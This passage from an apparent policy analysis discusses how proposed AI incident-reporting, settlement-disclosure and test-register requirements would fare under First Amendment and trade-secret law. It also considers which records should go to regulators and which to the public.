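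State lawmakers could split the package. Settlement reports and the ban on silencing clauses concern injured consumers, many of them children, and would have a better chance of surviving in a consumer or child safety law. Incident reports and the test register are much more vulnerable. OpenAI hopes compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard, and Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum. A federal law with all six requirements would serve regulators better than three slightly different state systems, but a weak one that also cancelled the state laws would leave them worse off than they are now.

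### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence. A reporting requirement can therefore raise First Amendment problems even if the reports go only to a regulator.

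Both California laws required companies to give opinions about controversial content, whereas the date an agent entered someone else's server and the payment of a claim are facts. Courts are more lenient towards rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, though they disagree about how far this extends beyond advertising. The test register is the most vulnerable of the six, especially if an appeals court decides that chatbot output is protected speech. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by asking for scores on a defined test instead of the company's view of what is harmful. The case summaries should be safe from this challenge because the government would write them.

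In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company may be owed compensation if the government reveals its trade secrets after promising to protect them. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. A new law should therefore specify what the regulator will publish before developers submit their first reports, and should exclude attack methods and model designs from publication.

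### What regulators need and what the public needs

Only regulators need the individual settlement forms, documents from discovery, raw logs, details of attacks and full results of dangerous-capability tests. Companies whose systems are at risk need a prompt private warning. Publishing these records would give users little they could act on, and some of the records would help criminals or expose a family's private details.

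The public needs the case summaries, the results of self-harm tests on released chatbots, yearly counts of settlements and incidents, and each auditor's estimate of how many reports are missing. The counts should be published for each developer, or for groups of developers if one developer's count would identify a family. A parent choosing a chatbot can use the test results, and a journalist can compare the counts with court records.

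Claimants also need a public index of the test register. The index could list only the product, subject and date of each test, and leave the results with the regulator. That would be enough for a family's lawyer to demand the records of a specific test. The index should leave out tests of unreleased models and tests whose subject alone would help an attacker, so it would be more useful after a death linked to a chatbot than after a breach like the one at Hugging Face.
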